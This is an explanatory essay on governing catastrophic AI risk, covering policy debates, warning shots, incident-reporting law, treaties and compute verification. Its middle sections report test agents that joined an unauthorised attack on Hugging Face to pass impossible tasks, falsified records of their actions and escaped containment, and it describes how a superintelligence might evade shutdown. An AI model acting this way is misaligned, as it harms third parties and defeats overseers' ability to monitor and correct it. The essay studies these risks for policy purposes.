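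Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work. Nuclear treaties could limit the spread of weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are widely known and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. To keep a capability from attackers, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers could publish. American officials once tried to limit the spread of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

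Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make attacks harder to carry out. Governments could pay experts to look for weaknesses in the software that hospitals, schools and power grids use. They could also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would hinder someone building a pathogen whether or not AI had helped. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human. Those tools were free to everyone, and defenders made good use of them.

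How much a restriction achieves depends on what people do with the time it gives them. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in January and open-weight models match it in July. Keeping the closed model off the market gives defenders six months at most. That may be enough to fix the most widely used programs. But if a country's hospitals need two years to secure their systems, attackers will still have eighteen months to exploit them. If nobody uses the delay to secure anything, the restriction only postpones the attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this argument, because they think testing before release could give defenders a useful head start.

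Resilience may be the better policy, but it may also arrive too late, because the lag is only months long. Hospitals can't replace their computer systems in a few months, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little so far. They blame a political system in which resilience requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, while a president can restrict a company alone. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and audits.

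The lag can also change. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. If open-weight developers depend heavily on distillation, keeping the best closed models from the public would slow them down too, and a restriction would gain more time than today's lag suggests, though nobody knows how much more. Anthropic's tests after the June order give some reason for pessimism, at least about ordinary hacking skills, because even weaker models could reproduce what Fable had done.

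Both sides of this argument are mostly concerned with misuse, where the danger grows as more people gain a capability. Loss of control could begin with a single developer, before any open-weight model had caught up. Strong cybersecurity would help contain an AI system that tried to escape, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay, but it would be much less reassuring if the system could find weaknesses that no human defender had thought of. A government would need authority over training and internal testing to prevent loss of control, and the June order did not cover either. An American law could provide that authority over American companies, but not over a laboratory in China.

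## Do smaller accidents lead to correction before a large one?

Courts, insurers and legislatures mostly act after something has gone wrong, so they can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller accidents come first and people learn the right lesson from them. Many people expect a dangerous AI system to show several warning signs before it can do irreversible harm, and they expect somebody to step in.

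### The checkpoints argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument and reconstruct it from remarks by several well-known sceptics. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" is simple: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI system were trying to wipe them out and would turn the computers off. (By 2023 he thought that AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.) The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy, which is a long way off.

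Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in three premises:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

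They conclude that people can prevent the threat by making good decisions along the way. But trusting society to correct the risk on its own requires a stronger conclusion, that people *will* make those decisions, which the three premises don't support.

Four of the five checkpoints come after somebody has built a superintelligence, so they are useful only if people can still stop it. Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in these late checkpoints. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, or hack into weapons facilities. It could prepare for a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere, or by making itself so essential to power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage.

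The first checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, is more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. People would also have to cooperate so that nobody built it. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some of their work, but separately and for weeks at a time.

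Between these early and late checkpoints, AI systems may for a time be capable enough to break out of a test but too weak to stay out. Accidents in that period could show people the danger while they can still do something about it. An incident that reveals a danger without being a catastrophe is called a warning shot.

### What turns an accident into a warning

Warning shots give less protection the more of them people need before they act. Suppose one AI accident in fifty is a catastrophe and the rest are minor. If people fix the underlying problem after the first accident, the chance that they are too late is 2 per cent. If they need ten accidents, the chance that at least one of the ten is a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent. If they need fifty, it is about 64 per cent.

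Those figures assume that small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes, which would not be true of a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt frontier AI development, doubt that people will learn quickly. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that clear warning signs are unlikely, since an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. People can explain away each incident by saying that the test was contrived, the behaviour was rare, or the model may have been playing a role. The developer then retrains the model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it.

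They contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the fire's probable cause and redesign the craft. Six of the seven crews NASA later sent to land on the moon landed there. AI developers can't yet trace a model's misbehaviour to a faulty part in the same way.

People can draw the wrong lesson even from a clear disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Covid-19. The possibility that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, which scientists still dispute, did not end experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 such research continued largely unhindered, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Even when a shock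 does prompt a forceful response, it is most useful to people who already have a plan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do.

Events in the year before the Hugging Face attack support some of this pessimism. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, lists incidents that policymakers largely ignored. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without being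 told to, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document. The essay says the July attack got policymakers' attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the companies themselves stressed how much it mattered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them managed to communicate, and that about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but went ahead. Hugging Face detected and stopped the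 attack, and disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

METR's investigation had limits that OpenAI helped to set. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

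The agents researched ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded in small ways in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. This is worrying because people need accurate records to learn from an accident, and more capable systems may be better at corrupting them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

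Within a day of OpenAI's announcement, people had drawn three different lessons from the incident, and a legislator who wanted to act on the warning could have followed any of them. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quote Marius Hobbhahn, the head of an AI testing company, who took it as clear evidence that society doesn't know how to make powerful agents fully safe. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack, because American companies' models refused requests that looked too much like hacking. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, instead expected governments to restrict open models with strong hacking abilities.

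### What OpenAI did

In response, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let the work resume in stages.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI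 training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It would now monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored, which suggests the change was more than cosmetic.

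The new controls did not stop the next escape. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four days later a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

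During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI wanted safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

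An optimist can reasonably say that correction worked as it should, because OpenAI found faults while it could still stop its models and tightened its controls after each one. A pessimist can reply that OpenAI improved containment without showing that it understood why its models kept trying to escape. OpenAI promised more alignment training, but outsiders have little evidence about whether it worked. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy dealt with the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may be training a different model.

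### What other developers and governments did

OpenAI's disclosure made other accidents visible. Anthropic reviewed its records and found three similar cases, and Meta revealed another on 6 August. Before July, few people outside these companies could have known how common such escapes were.

Anthropic did not pause that summer. It argued in a risk report that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping, though the frontier developers signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI.

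Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers over certain powerful AI systems. Buie-Moltz reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that its sponsors explicitly cited the attack. The other, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June draft. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data about the incident. California sued the company in November.

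OpenAI changed its lobbying too. On 9 September, its head of global affairs called on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane also endorsed four California bills awaiting the governor's decision, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support.

Lehane also wanted compatible rules in other countries, because a failure at one developer could do damage far outside its home country. The European Commission's power to fine developers began in August, but legislators had set that date two years earlier, so the attack did not prompt it.

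### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

Under state law, smaller accidents probably don't lead to correction before a large one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, LawAI, 2026) examines the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Only California's was in force in July, but all three define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. Even loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so none of those three categories applied.

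The fourth category requires no injury, but an incident must meet three tests. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the incident must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think the July attack arguably met the first two tests, though deception is hard to define. They consider the third the hardest to satisfy, because the attack did limited financial damage and was far from an event that kills dozens of people. A company that did have to report could comply by giving little more than the date and a short summary.

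Rules triggered by damage make more sense for car crashes, which officials can learn from afterwards. When a danger could be irreversible, the most valuable reports arrive before anyone is hurt. In the fifty-accident example, a rule that ignored the harmless accidents could leave officials without the warnings they needed to act early. The fourth category is meant to fill this gap, but a company may not know whether an incident reveals a greater catastrophic risk until somebody has investigated it, and the report should prompt that investigation.

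Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, whether or not they caused harm. A short initial notice could be enough while a company was still dealing with the incident. States could reserve the narrower definition for duties that cost companies more. Officials would also need powers to investigate and to share information with the federal government. Some of the state laws now restrict such sharing.

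OpenAI has proposed a narrower duty. A developer would have to notify an organisation promptly if one of the developer's models got past the organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed the organisation's protected systems or confidential data. Hugging Face would have been entitled to this notice in July. But the proposal would not cover an escape like the one on 20 September unless the model also broke into somebody else's systems. OpenAI separately supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but in September it was still working out which ones.

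Stricter rules could make companies less willing to look for or report problems. Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, fears that companies would hide problems if every report could trigger a punishment or a shutdown. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in rules that apply only when a company assesses its risks, since it could avoid them by assessing less. They suggest minimum standards for assessments, confidentiality, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Companies also have a reason to stay quiet when disclosure is voluntary, because the most open ones attract the most criticism. In July, OpenAI came forward after the victim had already made the breach public.

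### What would have happened anyway

OpenAI would probably have slowed some of its work in August even without the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it published in April 2025, already required extra safeguards during development for any model that reached the "critical" threshold. Astra had nothing to do with the attack, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

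Still, the attack very likely made the response faster and broader. In its announcement, OpenAI cited both the attack and Astra as reasons for urgency. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, though the company may have had early results by then. The restrictions OpenAI imposed immediately after the attack and Anthropic's search of its own records are easier to attribute to the attack. The September pause followed directly from the second escape.

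The attack's effect on government is harder to find. Federal officials had already become more interventionist after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the executive order and export controls of June came before the attack. In 2025, California legislators had already introduced at least two of the four bills that OpenAI endorsed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, thought the attack might not lead to regulation on its own but would add to a series of alarms. That may be its main political effect so far. Nearly five months after the attack, the strongest new controls were ones that OpenAI had imposed on itself and could relax. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill most clearly written in response to the attack, had not become law.

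## Can treaties restrain dangerous AI?

No country's laws can restrain careless developers everywhere, so a worldwide limit on dangerous AI would need an agreement between states. States have made such agreements about nuclear weapons, germ warfare and the ozone layer, with mixed results.

Economists would call safety from a global catastrophe a public good. Whiteside (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the lighthouse as the classic example. One ship can use the light without leaving less for the others, and nobody can stop passing ships from seeing it. Similarly, if the United States and China made AI safer at great expense, Brazil would be safer without paying anything.

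Suppose ten countries could each give up $10 billion a year in AI profits, and that each sacrifice made every country safer by an amount worth $3 billion. If all ten did so, each would gain $30 billion of safety for its $10 billion. But a country that dropped out would save $10 billion and lose only $3 billion of safety, so each would rather leave the sacrifice to the others.

Within a country, a government can fine those who don't pay their share. No government stands above states, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning it must be in countries' own interest to join and to keep their promises. Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that countries have an excellent record of complying with treaties. That may be because they make only promises they would have kept anyway. A country can also avoid obligations by never joining, or by giving notice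 and leaving.

Punishing a country that drops out is difficult because the punishment often hurts the countries that impose it. In the example, the other nine can't credibly threaten to abandon the agreement too, because each still gains $17 billion from it. With only two countries, the threat can be credible. If each $10 billion sacrifice gives both countries $6 billion of safety each, then when one country stops, the other is paying $10 billion for $6 billion of safety and does better to stop too. Each knows this, so both have a reason to continue. Barrett finds a similar difference between two countries and three or more in theoretical models. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. It will be less encouraging if many more countries learn to build dangerous systems.

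### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a shared disaster might make countries cooperate without any punishment. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each group member 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a larger sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but they were free to break their pledges.

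In the simplest version, the students knew that each would lose €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the others bought their share, a student who cheated by buying only the ten cheap chips would save €5 but lose €15, because the group would fall short.

In another version, the students knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. A computerised spinning wheel chose the number after they had paid. The group's best plan was to buy all 200 chips. But once it had 100, each further chip cost €1 and reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the buyer.

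Barrett and Dannenberg also ran both versions with an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average number of chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't, they proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but most then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Sixteen of the twenty groups that didn't know the threshold made disaster certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 per cent, but the wheel still landed on disaster for all four.

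AI resembles the versions of the experiment with an uncertain threshold. Nobody knows which capability would let a system permanently escape human control, or how much training would produce it. Each developer can therefore tell itself that one more model will probably be safe. The experiment also suggests that governments wouldn't need to agree on how bad the disaster would be, since uncertainty about the loss didn't reduce cooperation. But the students always stood to lose at least €10, whereas some governments may doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe at all.

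Negotiators could choose a limit themselves, such as a maximum amount of computing for training, but it would not have the same effect as a known threshold, because everyone would realise that crossing it slightly might do no harm. Better science could help more. According to the theory in Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, cooperation should succeed once uncertainty about the threshold is small enough. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, students would have had reason to buy enough chips if they had known the threshold to within about 16 chips instead of 100. People cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

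The students played once, for small sums, and couldn't punish one another. Countries deal with each other for decades and can restrict trade with those that refuse to cooperate, the remedy Barrett and Dannenberg recommend.

### Do treaties usually work?

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found 224 studies that measured these effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. The review found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security.

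Outside trade and finance, enforcement measures, including financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's governing body, were the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against an AI treaty that would only require countries to report what they were doing.

Trade treaties have an advantage that an AI treaty would lack. If one country breaks its promise and raises a tariff, a country it hurts can retaliate against only the violator. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with disarmament, where one country's violation concerns every other country, so independent inspection is more important.

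The review can't show that other treaties are useless. Countries choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to know how they would have behaved without them. They may also accept strong enforcement only for rules they already want to follow, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Hoffman and colleagues combined results by their statistical strength, so their figures don't measure how large the effects were. Researchers also can't count a nuclear war that a treaty helped to prevent.

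The review also left out treaties between only two countries. Under one such treaty, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch the destruction. An agreement between the United States and China might be more like that treaty than like most of those in the review.

### Ozone, nuclear weapons and germ warfare

Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987 agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. They have since cut ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent from 1990 levels. The chemical industry had fought regulation for a decade, but by the time of the treaty the manufacturer DuPont had begun to develop profitable substitutes. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. Barrett explains that the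 threat of these restrictions was credible because members gained from imposing them, since production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. Rich countries paid poorer ones to help them comply.

Some economists argue that environmental treaties merely write down what countries would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol did change what countries did.

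Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Inspection is possible because making bomb-grade uranium or plutonium takes large, specialised plants. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, since American promises to defend allies also made them less interested in building their own weapons. It also failed to stop India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later.

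Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop or keep biological weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its original sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was only in 1992 that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military was responsible. Negotiators later spent years on a plan for inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets.

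AI has something in common with each case. Like biological research, it has many peaceful uses, and a dangerous project can look legitimate from outside. But the largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could track much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Members of an AI treaty could also refuse to sell those chips to countries that stayed out, much as Montreal's members restricted trade in CFCs. However, while DuPont could sell other chemicals instead of CFCs, a government that gave up more powerful AI would have no equivalent substitute.

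### Which disasters led to agreements?

Negotiators often need a shock before they act, but the size of the shock is a poor guide to what they will achieve.

| Event | International response |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No new treaty |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, two years later |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months |
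| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Stronger global health rules in 2005, within an existing system |
| Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 | A non-binding action plan |
| Covid-19 pandemic, from 2019 | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States or any direct power to enforce it |

Chernobyl's fallout crossed many borders, and scientists could trace it to one reactor. The IAEA already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and it could draft treaties quickly. Agreement was also easier because the two conventions only required countries to warn one another of a nuclear accident and cooperate in an emergency, not to close any reactors. Covid-19 was far deadlier, but governments disagreed about how it began and put their own populations first when vaccines were scarce.

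The culprit in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was obvious once OpenAI came forward. But both companies were based in the United States, so other governments could treat the attack as an American problem. An AI system that shut down power grids across Europe would be harder for them to ignore. Even then, no AI agency has the IAEA's combination of technical staff, inspectors and experience in drafting treaties.

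### What exists for AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Parties to the treaty must make sure AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they don't have to apply it to national security. China took no part in the negotiations. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that the treaty does not specifically address existential risk.

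In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts, who will publish a yearly summary of the scientific evidence on AI, and a dialogue at which governments discuss how to manage AI. Both exclude military AI, and neither can require a country to do anything. The panel could still be useful if it narrowed the disagreement about at what point AI becomes dangerous.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" where China refers to AI. President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology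 in general, so the American name is less ambitious than it sounds. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

The new channel resembles the conventions that followed Chernobyl. A quick warning could help if an AI system escaped and spread across borders, or if one government mistook an accident for an attack. But neither country promised to limit what its developers build. In November 2024 the two countries' presidents had also agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement concerns a possible catastrophe, but it was a political statement with no means of checking compliance.

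Some existing international rules already cover misuse of AI. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids governments to make biological weapons, whether or not AI helps design them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that this treaty and a UN Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. But governments would have to agree on that reading, which is difficult in the current political climate.

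Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. Lawyers still dispute what that principle requires. Even if this duty exists, no international court could make the United States or China halt a training run. Binding rules on catastrophic risk from advanced models come from domestic and European law, and no treaty yet obliges a state to limit how powerful its AI systems become.

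### Could inspectors verify a limit on training?

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Countries would also have to keep large groups of AI chips where inspectors could monitor them.

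Chips are the best place to start because, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note in *AI Survival Stories*, the ones used to train large models are scarce and extremely difficult to make. The paper cites a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the fingerprints matched the record. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

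Random checks can detect violations even when inspectors examine few chips. Suppose a country uses 5 per cent of its registered chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors examine 100 registered chips at random. If each check is reliable, the chance that they miss the run is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. But if the country uses chips that it never registered, the inspectors could examine every chip on their list and find nothing. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without tracking them in this way, and China is working hard to make its own chips.

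Like the thresholds in state law, a fixed limit would go out of date as training became more efficient. Governments could keep lowering it, but smaller runs are easier to hide. The institute's draft would therefore also restrict some AI research. Inspectors would find these restrictions much harder to check, since developing a new training method may take only a few people and a modest number of computers.

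Inspectors can't easily tell forbidden work from ordinary business. The same chips can train a model one day and run it for customers the next. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of the time producing answers to be scored, which can look like normal use. Inspectors could learn more by examining the software closely, but countries would worry about exposing secrets, as the United States did over biological weapons inspections.

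Even if inspectors catch a violation, other countries need time to respond before the developer finishes training. North Korea tested a bomb more than three years after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and diplomacy and sanctions still didn't stop it. A forbidden training run might take only months. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI has any equivalent of enriched uranium. Their doubt is too strong for today's largest runs, but it becomes more convincing as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

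### A ban that lasts

Cappelen and his co-authors, all philosophers, ask how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. In one of their "survival stories", the technology never becomes powerful enough to destroy us because the science is too hard. In another, the "cultural plateau", humanity bans research that could make it that powerful. The remaining stories depend on powerful systems having harmless goals, or on people detecting and disabling the dangerous ones.

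A cultural plateau is attractive because it would avoid the problem of controlling a superintelligence by ensuring that nobody builds one. Governments could allow today's systems and ban more powerful ones, though they would struggle to define the line between them. They could also ban machine learning altogether or, most drastically, programming languages. Treaties might enforce the ban, as they do for chemical weapons, and a strong taboo might help, as it has with human cloning.

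Cappelen and colleagues doubt that treaties will restrain dangerous AI. There is no worldwide agreement that AI threatens human survival. AI is also very profitable, and the more people depend on it, the harder it will be to stop. Even governments that agreed about the danger would face a public-good problem, because each would benefit from the others' restraint even if it showed none itself.

People might overcome these obstacles through public debate, as they did in abolishing chattel slavery. Rulers might also ban further AI development because it threatened their power. AI systems might even persuade people to stop, perhaps to avoid being replaced by more capable successors.

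An accident might also lead to a treaty. It would need to be large enough to frighten people, but larger accidents are less likely to happen before it is too late. People would also have to see that an AI system had caused it and that a small technical change couldn't have prevented it. People could see that an AI system had caused the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI could promise to fix the problem with better monitoring and containment. Even a large number of deaths may not be enough, since cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide and no country has banned them.

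Cappelen and colleagues mention the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the age of passenger airships, and Three Mile Island, after which American companies stopped ordering nuclear reactors for decades. But aeroplanes were already a promising competitor to airships, and fear of nuclear accidents slowed the nuclear industry without stopping it for good. Two new reactors opened in the US state of Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

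They are pessimistic partly because they want a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, but an 82 per cent chance of lasting twenty. A twenty-year ban could be very valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control powerful systems, or even just to find out where the dangerous threshold lies. Governments would still need to be motivated by fear of a catastrophe to adopt it, so it would be a deliberate effort to reduce existential risk rather than a by-product of managing AI's everyday harms.

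## Do technical fixes for today's AI carry over to more powerful systems?

Companies already pay researchers to make today's AI systems do what customers want, so learning how to control powerful AI doesn't have to wait for a ban. If the methods keep working as AI becomes more powerful, this commercial work will remove much of the danger from misalignment. But methods that work only on weaker systems and in familiar situations could leave the danger in place and make it harder to see.

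### Are future accidents larger versions of today's?

The continuity view holds that the faults behind present accidents are small versions of the ones that would cause a catastrophe. Its best-known source is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other mistakes in building a system. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision. The same mistake would do far more damage in a system that ran a power grid, but researchers can study it now in systems where it does little or no harm.

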